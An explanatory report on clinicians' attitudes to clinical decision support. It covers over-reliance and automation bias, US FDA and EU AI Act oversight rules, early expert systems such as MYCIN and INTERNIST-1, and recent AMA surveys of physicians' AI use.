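# How nurses and doctors see clinical decision support: a supporting role, transparency and over-reliance

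## What clinical decision support is, and what a supporting role means

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives health staff information or advice about a particular patient at the time of a decision. Examples include a pop-up about a drug allergy, a program that scores every patient on a ward for the risk of getting worse, and one that drafts a treatment plan from the notes. Since 1981, researchers have asked clinicians what they want from such tools, and many nurses and doctors have answered that software should inform their decisions, not make them. They have also worried about reasoning they cannot see, patients who do not fit the usual pattern, disrupted teamwork, and staff following bad advice.

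The tools are widely used, but it is less clear that they help patients. *The effects of computerised decision support systems on nursing and allied health* (Thompson, Mebrahtu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 35 comparative studies, most of them about nurses. Staff with CDS did better on 47% of the measures of care, such as hand disinfection and insulin dosing, and their patients did better on about 41% of the outcomes, such as falls and pressure ulcers. Almost all the studies had a high risk of bias, and the last search was in February 2021, before hospitals began trying the current generation of language models.

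### One patient, four roles

Take an invented patient, a woman of 71 on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. During the evening her heart rate and temperature climb and her blood pressure slips. This could be the start of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or it could be pain and the ordinary aftermath of surgery. Software with access to her record could do any of four things:

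1. Summarise the record. One screen shows the operation, the trend in her vital signs, her latest blood results and her penicillin allergy. The staff work out for themselves whether something is wrong.
2. Raise a warning. The nurse gets an alert that the patient's risk of sepsis is high, and has to decide whether to believe it and whom to call.
3. Recommend a treatment. The software proposes blood cultures and a named antibiotic that is safe with her allergy. The doctor accepts, changes or declines the proposal.
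4. Act unless stopped. The software places the orders itself, and the pharmacy sends the antibiotic unless a doctor cancels within 15 minutes.

Software has a supporting role when it informs or checks a decision that a clinician makes and answers for. If it only gives a summary, a warning or a recommendation, a patient gets no antibiotic until a clinician orders one. If the software places the order itself, she gets the drug unless someone intervenes, which the doctor may be too busy with another patient to do. That makes the software the primary decision-maker, even though the doctor can cancel the order.

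The ladder describes how a tool is designed to work, but clinicians can use it differently in practice. A doctor who signs every recommendation without opening the chart has handed over the decision, even if the manual says the tool only supports it. A summary can also influence a decision, for example by leaving out an allergy.

Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making To Bridge*, call "decision support" a misnomer. They argue that most such tools give doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own judgement, instead of helping them reason. They did not test this argument on users. It applies most to warnings and recommendations, which give an answer before the clinician has formed a view, and much less to a good summary.

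*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) divides the ladder differently, into five scenarios based on what the AI influences: what a patient knows, what a clinician knows, when a patient is seen, what the diagnosis is, and how treatment proceeds. A separate step for timing is useful because a tool that only reorders a queue can still harm the people who wait. The study's six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals included health staff, patients, students and others. Participants wanted more transparency as the perceived risk rose from information tools to treatment tools. Transparency here means what users learn about a tool's data, tested accuracy, limits and reasons for a given output. Human review of automated decisions was the most critical item, supported by 84% of participants.

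### Written rules, trained models and language models

How much a clinician can check depends partly on how the software works. The oldest and simplest kind follows "if this, then that" rules, which experts write from guidelines. Suppose a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more toxic when potassium is low, and the software flags the patient's low potassium. It can show everything the alert is based on: the rule, the prescription, the blood result and the guideline behind the rule. A doctor who disagrees can identify exactly which part they dispute, perhaps because the blood result is two days old. But a rule covers only the situations its writers foresaw. According to Thompson and colleagues, rule-based systems remain more common than machine learning in the work of nurses and allied health professionals, such as physiotherapists and paramedics.

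A model trained on records instead uses statistical patterns that a computer finds in past patients' data, such as links between vital signs, blood results and later sepsis, to give each new patient a score. Some of these models are simple enough for a nurse to add up the points by hand. Others combine so many inputs that nobody can follow the calculation, so developers add a second method that estimates which inputs raised a particular score. This counts as an explanation, the part of transparency that gives reasons for one output, but it explains the score rather than the patient's condition. If a rising heart rate contributed most to the score, the cause could still be infection or pain.

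Sokol and colleagues illustrate what a score can miss with two patients, one declining and one recovering, whose data are the same at one moment. A model that uses only the data from that moment gives both the same prediction, though one may be ready to go home and the other may soon need critical care. Listing the most important inputs would not help, because the list would be the same for both patients. Developers can, however, show which patients they tested a trained model on, how often it was right, and for which groups they have no results.

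Large language models (LLMs) are AI models, trained on text, that can read notes and write advice in ordinary language. The reasons they give are the most readable but need the most care, because they are also generated text and may not match the process that produced the recommendation. Developers can help by having the model retrieve and cite guidelines or lines from the patient's notes, so the doctor can look them up. Checking these citations catches invented facts but does little to catch relevant notes that the model missed.

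### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means following a tool's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The doctor over-relies on the sepsis alert by starting antibiotics because of it when the woman on the ward is only in pain, and under-relies on it by dismissing it when she does have sepsis. Both can happen with the same tool on the same ward. In their survey of earlier research, Bjelogrlic and colleagues report that novices tend to over-rely, because they are worse at spotting errors, while experts may under-rely.

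Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves, which leads to over-reliance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, divides the resulting mistakes into two types in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Errors of commission come from following incorrect advice. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared, as when a nurse notices a patient's falling blood pressure but waits because no alarm has sounded. These errors are easy to overlook because there is no bad advice to point to afterwards.

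Each time a clinician follows wrong advice from a tool, that is a case of over-reliance, but counting such cases does not by itself prove automation bias, which is a tendency to trust the tool too much. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor working alone is right in 80. A doctor who always follows the tool will make 10 mistakes instead of 20. All ten are over-reliance by definition, but whether the doctor trusted the tool too much depends on how many of them the doctor would have got right without it or could have caught with a reasonable check. Researchers therefore need to compare aided decisions with unaided ones before they can conclude that there is bias, and several experiments have done so.

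Explanations are the remedy clinicians most often ask for, as doctors already did in 1981, but they do not work reliably. The research that Bjelogrlic and colleagues survey includes studies in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance, and some in which they increased it. Explanations helped when they made the advice easier to check.

### The legal tests in the United States

American law contains its own version of the supporting role. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device, and so out of FDA's device rules. The provision is in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, the official text of that part of the federal code. Software escapes only if it meets all four conditions:

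- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. Advice to patients does not qualify.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional is not meant to "rely primarily" on them.

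The independent-review condition comes closest to what clinicians mean by a supporting role. But it depends on what the maker intends, so a tool with excellent documentation could meet it even if nobody on the ward reads that documentation.

To meet this criterion, FDA recommends that makers name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the evidence fits their own patients. The output should also flag problems in the individual patient's data, such as missing or unexpected values. FDA applies these recommendations to complex and proprietary software too.

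FDA has changed how it interprets the conditions. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), despite its title, is a transcript of the September 2022 guidance. In that version, FDA treated automation bias as a reason software might fail the condition about recommendations. It argued that users are more likely to accept a single answer than to weigh a list of options, and that urgency makes this worse because users have no time to consider anything else. FDA therefore held that software that gave one specific answer, or that supported urgent decisions, directed the clinician's judgement and remained a device.

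FDA revised the guidance twice in January 2026. It kept the definition of automation bias but moved its discussion of the bias to the independent-review condition, and it dropped the passage on single answers. FDA officials went through the changes at a public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). Urgency now counts against software only under the independent-review condition. Software that gives one specific answer still formally fails the recommendation condition, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA also added advice to avoid information overload and to put the information most relevant to the decision first.

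The result does not follow the order of the ladder. Software that recommends one specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics can now avoid device regulation in practice. A sepsis alarm is still regulated as a device, even though a warning leaves more of the decision to the doctor than a named drug does. FDA makes the same distinction between two versions of a heart-risk calculator. It will not pursue one that predicts future cardiovascular events in general, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. The most important factor is whether the clinician has time to check the output. That is a sensible criterion, but FDA cites only one paper for the claim that urgency increases automation bias. M. L. Cummings presented it at an aerospace conference in 2004.

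An official at the FDA briefing in March 2026 said that software with an LLM may also meet the independent-review condition if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations. Asked what usability evidence would demonstrate such review, the official said FDA had no specific recommendations. This largely leaves the maker to decide what evidence is enough, even though an LLM's stated reasons may not be the real basis for its recommendations.

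These rules appear to come from FDA's own approach to regulation rather than from what clinicians asked for in surveys. At a webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), an FDA official explained that the Cures Act had largely written into law the agency's existing leniency towards low-risk software. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that FDA's commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" with the 2026 revision, and that the agency issued the new text without seeking public comment.

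### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general regulation on artificial intelligence, requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

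In the United States, a tool may fall outside device regulation if a professional can properly check its advice, whereas the EU requires human oversight of products that are already regulated. Being able to override a system is also a weaker requirement than being able to review the basis of its advice. The software that orders antibiotics unless a doctor cancels, for example, meets the weaker requirement by design.

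Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of medical AI. It belongs to the part of the Act that legislators postponed through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Medical devices come under the 2028 date.

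MedTech Europe, a device industry trade body, was disappointed that medical devices got no exemption and wanted the AI requirements handled through existing device law (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) pointed out in January that a separate European Commission proposal of December 2025 might have that effect, so the 2028 date may change.

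### What interviews, questionnaires and experiments can establish

Evidence about clinicians' views comes mostly from interviews and questionnaires, and evidence about their behaviour mostly from experiments. An interviewer can ask a nurse why she ignores an alarm, follow up on her answer and learn of a reason that no questionnaire designer had thought of. Twelve such interviews can show the range of reasons, but not how common each one is. If eight of the twelve nurses mention false alarms, that doesn't mean two-thirds of all nurses are bothered by them. The other four may also be bothered by false alarms but have been talking about something else.

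The Geneva workshops have the same limit. Bjelogrlic and colleagues chose 31 people from 44 applicants and added four later, and between 20 and 29 attended each session. Only 11 of the original 31 were health professionals. The researchers warn that a single self-selected panel cannot yield population estimates, so the panel's 84% support for human review cannot be generalized to European clinicians.

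Questionnaires can show how common an opinion is if enough of the right people reply, but people will rate almost anything they are asked about. At the start of the Geneva project, 13 of 29 respondents had never heard of AI transparency, yet 25 of the 29 rated it important or very important, so at least nine endorsed an idea that was new to them. Their answers may be sincere, but they are a weak guide to what those people would use or pay attention to during a shift.

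A similar problem arises whenever researchers ask about a tool that does not exist yet. Each respondent imagines a different tool, usually one without false alarms or extra clicks. Staff who have used a real system for six months know about both, so their complaints are more informative. But their accounts are also incomplete, because users rarely learn about patients the tool missed, and those who disliked it most may have stopped using it before the interviews.

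Experiments measure what people do. Typically, clinicians work through written cases with advice that the researchers have made right in some cases and wrong in others, while a comparison group gets no advice. If the researchers assign clinicians to the groups at random, a difference between the groups' decisions is good evidence that the advice caused it. Researchers can also test whether doctors who insist on making their own decisions still do so when the software is wrong. But a doctor with a written case has no other patients waiting and no colleague to ask, and nobody is harmed by a mistake, so over-reliance could be more or less common in an experiment than on a ward.

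## The first surveys of doctors: MYCIN and its successors

Early surveys asked doctors what they thought of computers in general. In 1980 two researchers at Stanford University asked them more specifically what a program that gives clinical advice should be able to do. One of the researchers, Edward Shortliffe, had spent much of the 1970s working on MYCIN, a program that advised on antibiotics, and the team's experience with it shaped the survey questions.

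### How MYCIN gave advice

MYCIN covered infections of the blood and, later, meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat these before the laboratory identifies the microbe, so they rely on indirect evidence such as the patient's age or a recent operation. The team turned specialists' knowledge of such evidence into if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion.

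The program worked backwards from the treatment. To choose drugs, it needed a list of likely microbes, so it searched for rules that could add a microbe to the list or remove one. If a rule depended on a missing fact, the program prompted the doctor to enter it.

*Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session from June 1978 about a real patient, a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis but no visible bacteria in his spinal fluid. MYCIN had no part in his treatment. Question 35 was whether he had caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the user typed WHY. The program listed what it had already established, for example that the infection was bacterial and that the man had never had neurosurgery. It then printed the rule it was trying to apply, which treated a hospital-acquired infection as evidence for *E. coli*, with a strength of 0.75 where 1 means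 certainty, and for three other bacteria. The user next typed HOW to see the basis for concluding that the infection was bacterial, and the program listed seven rules by number. After question 43 it recommended ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses for the man's weight. When the user struck out ampicillin, the program offered the next best combination.

These answers gave the rule but often not the medical reason behind it. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) gives the example of a rule that paired two antibiotics, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside, without mentioning that they work better together against a serious *Pseudomonas* infection, which a specialist would know but a novice might not. Wallis and Shortliffe wanted explanations to help developers find errors, assure users that the reasoning was logical, persuade them to accept unexpected advice,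 and teach them, but they did not list helping a doctor at the bedside notice that the advice is wrong.

### Good advice that stayed out of the clinic

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. Five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a trainee in the specialty, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student prescribed for each patient from the same written summaries that the team entered into MYCIN. MYCIN's prescriptions and the treatment the patients had actually received brought the total to ten sets. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

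The raters found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time. The best Stanford specialist scored 62.5%, the five specialists averaged 55.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN and the patients' own doctors both covered every treatable microbe, but in six of the ten cases the doctors had given two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, which suggests it did about as well as the specialists on the ten cases. The test was also narrow, because other people had already examined the patients and written up the findings.

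MYCIN never went into routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter in the team's 1984 book about the project, attributes this mostly to practical problems. Doctors seemed satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could have taken 30 minutes or an hour. A doctor who knew the crucial fact had to wait for the program to ask about it, because the team had avoided the problem of getting a computer to understand free text. The project was also losing its infectious disease experts, funding was hard to find, and the researchers preferred to start something new.

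The MYCIN team never offered the program to doctors in a clinic, so doctors did not reject it. The researchers predicted it would fail there and designed their next program, ONCOCIN, to address the problems they had identified. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy, and Stanford's cancer clinic began using it in May 1981. It replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in. Using ONCOCIN took five to seven minutes, and doctors could enter most of the data in any order and change the recommended treatment.

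### What doctors asked for in 1980

The main group surveyed in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) was 85 doctors, 90% of those registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. For comparison, the researchers wrote to a random sample of 149 doctors from Stanford's clinical faculty and nearby affiliated practices, and 61 (41%) replied. These doctors could also have attended the tutorial, but none had registered. Twenty-nine tutorial attendees who were not physicians also filled in the questionnaire.

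The questionnaire measured acceptance, expectations and demands. For acceptance, doctors considered eight real or imagined uses of computers, from keeping medical records to standing in for doctors in underserved areas. They then rated 17 statements about how consultation systems would affect medicine and 15 about what the systems should be able to do.

On average, doctors accepted 5.5 of the eight uses. They were more willing to accept programs that helped them with their work than programs that took over part of it. Surgeons were the most reluctant, accepting 4.4 uses on average, compared with 6.0 among doctors in medical fields such as internal medicine and paediatrics.

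Of all the demands, doctors rated the ability to explain advice highest, and their ratings varied least on it. The figures are averages for all 146 doctors, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

| A consultation system should… | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
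| make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 |
| show common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate how physicians think | 0.64 |
| not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| respond to speech, without typing | 0.26 |
| not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 |
| greatly reduce what physicians must learn and remember | −0.08 |
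| never make a mistake in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Doctors may have cared a great deal about accuracy despite the low ratings near the bottom. Those ratings were for statements that a system should *never* be wrong, and a doctor can reject that standard while still caring a great deal how often a system is wrong. The questionnaire also did not include a choice between an accurate program that could not explain itself and a less accurate one that could. Teach and Shortliffe may be right that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was, but they had not tested this conclusion.

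Doctors' expectations were mildly positive. Of the 17 possible effects, nearly all of them harms, they thought only three were more likely than not: more government control of their practices, patients blaming the computer for errors, and higher costs. The statement closest to over-reliance was that the systems would lead to "cookbook medicine" and less use of judgement. On average, doctors doubted this, though they disagreed a good deal.

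Half of the doctors at the tutorial filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average demand rating had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of the demands was the same, and their acceptance and expectations had hardly changed. Learning about the systems seems to have made these doctors demand more of them. The lecturers may have influenced this, since all 15 were researchers working on consultation systems and were likely to talk about the abilities they hoped to build.

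### How far the survey supports general claims

Doctors who sign up for a two-day computing tutorial are probably more interested in computers than most. They made up 58% of the respondents, and Teach and Shortliffe pooled their answers with those of the comparison group. That group only partly corrects this bias, because it also came from Stanford's faculty and affiliates, and the 59% who did not reply may have been the least interested. Teach and Shortliffe concede in a footnote that they "cannot generalize with certainty" to doctors nationally, but in their recommendations they see no reason to think a national survey would give markedly different results.

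The doctors surveyed would probably have been less optimistic if they had included more private practitioners and fewer computer enthusiasts. Tutorial registrants had more positive expectations than the comparison group. Academic doctors averaged 0.55 on the expectations scale, compared with 0.22 for private practitioners, and doctors with extensive computing experience scored well above those with little or none.

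The ranking of demands is more robust. Teach and Shortliffe found no differences between groups of doctors on that scale, and the non-physicians put the statements in almost the same order. But respondents could rank only what was on the list, which left out, for example, evidence that a system had helped patients. The Stanford team was also already convinced that explanation was crucial to acceptance. The survey is therefore good evidence that doctors around Stanford valued explanation above 14 other features, but much weaker evidence that doctors in general care most about explanation. The researchers did not survey nurses. Stronger support for the general claim has to come from later studies, including recent ones in which intensive care staff ask for explanations.

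*Why doctors don't use computers*, a later survey of medical students, residents and practising physicians, reports some of the same worries, about government control, privacy and legal problems. Attitudes in that survey were related to how much physicians used a real hospital information system, a link that Teach and Shortliffe could not check.

### INTERNIST-1 and patients who do not match the profile

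While the Stanford team worked on infections, a group at the University of Pittsburgh tried to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a program with profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each profile lists the disease's possible findings, with one number for how strongly each finding suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have that finding.

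In their sample session, the patient is a woman over 55 with jaundice. The user enters 50 findings that she has and 15 that she does not, all in the program's own vocabulary. The program then narrows the problem to two liver diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis, and asks for more results to tell them apart. The user keeps answering until the program reaches a diagnosis or runs out of useful questions.

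Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult published cases with a total of 43 major diagnoses. The program got 25 right, compared with 28 for the hospital's clinicians and 35 for the experts who had discussed the cases in print. However, the researchers had excluded any case with a major diagnosis that the program did not cover, and they judged the program too unreliable for clinical use.

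Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, argued that programs which match patients against stored profiles could hardly handle variation in how a disease presents. These programs also could not track an illness as it developed, or account for how a second disease or an earlier treatment had changed its presentation.

INTERNIST-1's scoring shows how this could happen. Fever, vomiting and loss of appetite are common in alcoholic hepatitis but also in many other illnesses, so each adds only 1 point to the score for that disease. If the user reports that one of them is absent, the score drops by 15 points. A patient with alcoholic hepatitis but none of the three symptoms therefore scores 48 points lower than one with all three. That is a serious handicap, because the program accepts a diagnosis only when it leads its nearest competitor by 90 points.

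Schwartz and his co-authors reviewed the field and did not run their own test, but their criticism fits the errors the Pittsburgh team had found, which included failures to represent how severe a finding was and the order in which symptoms appeared. They were just as critical of rule-based programs like MYCIN, whose rules could interact in ways their writers had not foreseen.

### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

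Miller and Masarie, two members of the Pittsburgh project, argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) that the early developers' ambitious model of decision support had contributed to the poor acceptance of their systems. In the oracle model, the doctor supplies the facts, answers the program's questions and waits for its verdict. Shortliffe agreed in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991), writing that the model's two main faults were that it wasted doctors' skill in observing patients and gave them too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to the case.

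In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Randolph Miller (2010) recalls that a typical INTERNIST-1 case took 60 to 90 minutes of a clinician's time. The developers came to realise that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard. Most need help with a particular question, but a full consultation makes them go through everything else.

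Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which Miller and Masarie developed in the 1980s, kept INTERNIST-1's disease profiles but let the doctor choose what to ask. A doctor could use it as an electronic textbook, for instance to look up which diseases resemble gout. If a patient had a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, the doctor could enter just those four findings. QMR would quickly return a ranked list of 135 possible explanations, with subacute bacterial endocarditis (an infection of the heart lining) at the top. The doctor then decided which were worth pursuing. Doctors who wanted a full INTERNIST-1 style consultation could still have one.

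A list of 135 diseases does not narrow the search much. Schwartz and his co-authors had said that such lists serve mainly to check that the doctor has not overlooked anything, which is an almost purely supporting role. It is hard to say how much the extra control added to QMR's appeal, because QMR also answered in seconds or minutes and ran on an ordinary personal computer, whereas INTERNIST-1 had required access to a machine at Stanford.

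### ATTENDING: the doctor proposes, the program comments

QMR could also critique a diagnosis that the doctor suggested. It listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that the patient lacked, and the ones worth checking next. Perry Miller, an anaesthetist at Yale (not the Miller of INTERNIST-1), had already built a system around this idea, called ATTENDING. *Critiquing Anesthetic Management* (Miller, 1983) describes how it worked. An anaesthetist gave ATTENDING a plan for a patient's anaesthetic before the operation, and the program commented on it. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) describes discussing the risks, and the trade-offs between them, as central to the method.

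In an invented example, a patient with asthma needs an urgent operation soon after a meal. The anaesthetist plans to give the anaesthetic through a face mask, because a tube in the windpipe could set off an asthma attack. A critiquing program would acknowledge that advantage but warn that the patient, with a full stomach, could vomit and inhale the contents. A tube would protect the lungs but carry some risk of an asthma attack, and a spinal anaesthetic might avoid both problems if the operation allows it. The anaesthetist would then decide whether to change the plan. With an oracle, the anaesthetist would instead have entered details of the asthma and the meal and been given a method.

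*ATTENDING*, another paper on the system, suggests that this approach might be more acceptable to doctors than programs that in effect tell them what to do, and might avoid some social, medical and legal drawbacks. These were hopes, and Teach and Shortliffe's questionnaire had not asked about critiquing. On the technical side, Schwartz and his co-authors thought it far easier for a program to check a doctor's plan than to produce one. A present-day tool in Nairobi clinics also comments on what the clinician has decided.

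Critiquing partly answers Sokol and colleagues' objection that decision support gives doctors a ready-made conclusion, because the doctor has to reach one before the program comments. But entering a plan takes time, and the doctor may already be happy with it. Doctors can also still rely too much on the program, by abandoning a sound plan because of a mistaken comment.

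## Which tasks doctors and nurses would hand over: surveys up to 2026

When Perry Miller built ATTENDING, most doctors had never used a program that gave clinical advice. Most American doctors now use AI at work, so researchers can ask which tasks they have handed over to it. Doctors mostly mention paperwork and looking things up, and say little about who decides on a diagnosis or treatment. Nurses use these tools for different work, and researchers have surveyed them less often.

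### What American doctors use AI for

The American Medical Association (AMA), a national organisation of doctors, surveyed physicians about AI in 2023, 2024 and early 2026. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which implies that software should have a supporting role. The latest survey, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), ran from 15 January to 2 February and included 1,692 physicians, half of whom had been in practice for 20 years or more. The AMA press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023.

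The 81% overstates use because the AMA included the 9% of doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The other 72% picked at least one use from a list of 17. The 2023 questionnaire had no "unsure" option, so the closest comparison excludes unsure doctors in later years. On that basis, use rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, slightly less than doubling. Lozovatsky (2025), in *Opportunities & Tensions*, presented 66% as the share of doctors using AI in 2024, but that figure also includes the 18% who were unsure.

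The AMA's report gives no response rate, and doctors who care about AI may have been more likely to reply. Healthcare Innovation's *AMA Survey* (2025) reports that the AMA used its own file of physicians' professional data for the 2024 wave. The 2026 wave listed two more uses than before and, unlike earlier waves, counted partly completed questionnaires. These changes could shift the total by some points but are unlikely to account for the 24-point rise since 2024.

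The figures for individual tasks are more informative than the total. Each is the share of doctors who said they had incorporated that use into their practice.

| Task | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising medical research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
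| Summarising a patient's chart | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Drafting replies to patients' online messages | not given | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

In 2023, more doctors used AI to help with diagnosis than to summarise research. Since then, the share using it to summarise research has risen by 33 percentage points, compared with six for diagnosis. In 2026, only about one in four doctors who named any use for AI included diagnosis.

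Even the 17% figure does not show whether the doctor or the software decides. A radiologist could tick "assistive diagnosis" for a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan, and a family doctor for a chatbot that suggests what a rash might be. They may also differ in whether they look at the software's answer before or after forming a view. The AMA's published results do not cover how often the software changed a doctor's mind.

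Some of the other uses are also clinical. If a doctor asks an AI tool how long to treat a kidney infection and prescribes what the summary recommends, this falls under summarising standards of care in the AMA's list, even though the treatment recommendation came from the software. The same is true of the treatment in a care plan that AI drafts and a doctor only skims. The figure for diagnosis may therefore understate AI's influence on treatment, particularly as research summaries are now the most common use.

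Lozovatsky reported that in the 2024 wave, more than four in ten doctors were unsure whether they used AI tools for clinical work. This is understandable when a hospital buys a record system with a risk score already built in, but it makes any self-reported figure for clinical use unreliable.

Doctors have taken up assistive diagnosis more slowly than they forecast. In late 2024, 52% of those who answered a question about timing said they already used it, would start immediately or would start within a year. About 14 months later, 17% of respondents were using it. The two groups differ, because in 2026 the AMA asked about timing only when doctors considered a use relevant to their practice, and it may have done the same in 2024. This probably explains only part of the gap. In 2026, 45% of the doctors who considered assistive diagnosis relevant said they already used it or expected to within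 the year.

### Expected benefits and lost skills

Although few doctors used AI for diagnosis, 74% expected it in 2026 to help their diagnostic ability, and 78% expected it to make their work more efficient. Patient privacy was the only matter on which more doctors expected harm than help. The share who said AI gives them an advantage in caring for patients rose from 65% in 2023 to 76% in 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned grew more slowly, from 30% to 37%, and another 40% in 2026 were equally excited and concerned.

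When doctors had to choose the area of greatest opportunity in 2024, 57% picked reducing administrative burdens through automation and 18% picked adding to physicians' capacity. *When physicians and patients view AI in different ways*, from the medical record software company athenahealth, shows a similar pattern. Doctors were most comfortable with AI for administration, patient education and documentation, and far fewer supported using it to guide treatment or determine a diagnosis. Of these doctors, 58% worried about over-reliance on AI for diagnosis and 61% worried about the loss of human interaction.

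When the AMA survey asked doctors how AI could affect their wellbeing and burnout, 70% ticked "offloading or replacing some clinical tasks", nearly as many as the 73% who ticked automated administration. Many doctors would evidently be glad to hand over some clinical work, which does not fit the usual summary that they want only support. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said in AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* that AI must "enhance—not replace—physicians". His position is compatible with the survey result, because a doctor can want to hand over a task and still keep the job. The survey does not identify which tasks doctors had in mind, and a doctor might answer very differently about renewing a stable patient's blood pressure tablets than about deciding whether to operate.

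Doctors also worry that people who hand over a task will forget how to do it. The AMA reports that 88% were at least mildly concerned about loss of skills. Seventy percent were somewhat or very concerned about today's medical students and residents, roughly 40% about their colleagues, and only 28% about themselves. Concern about their own skills was more common among doctors with less than ten years in practice (35%) than among those with more than 30 (21%).

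It makes sense to worry most about trainees, because a student who has never worked out a diagnosis unaided may not learn how, while an experienced surgeon who lets software write the notes risks getting rusty. But people also tend to think themselves less susceptible than others, and the survey answers cannot separate these two explanations. The answers are predictions about skill, which only a few studies have measured.

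Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* gives a similar figure, with 74% of clinicians naming "deskilling" as one of the greatest risks of over-reliance on AI. The survey is weaker evidence than the AMA's because Wolters Kluwer sells clinical decision support and has a commercial interest in which AI tools hospitals choose.

### Evidence, privacy and liability

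The AMA asked doctors to rate 21 conditions for adopting AI. In 2026, 88% said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and keep monitoring it, and 86% wanted assurances about data privacy from their own practice and the maker of its record system. Fewer considered it important that leaders in their field recommend a tool (48%) or that other physicians they know use it (44%). Half of a smaller group of 422 doctors put peer-reviewed literature among the top two kinds of evidence they look for.

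In Teach and Shortliffe's Stanford survey, doctors rated the ability to explain advice above every other feature, but the list of features left out evidence of benefit to patients. Neither the AMA's 2026 report nor the slides on its 2024 wave give a rating for explanations, though this doesn't show that doctors have stopped caring about them. These surveys therefore can't establish whether doctors would choose explanations or evidence of benefit if they had to pick one. A doctor might reasonably accept a well-tested tool without reasons for each output, as doctors do with many drugs whose mechanism is unclear. But trial results are averages over many patients, and a doctor who suspects that her patient is an exception needs something more specific.

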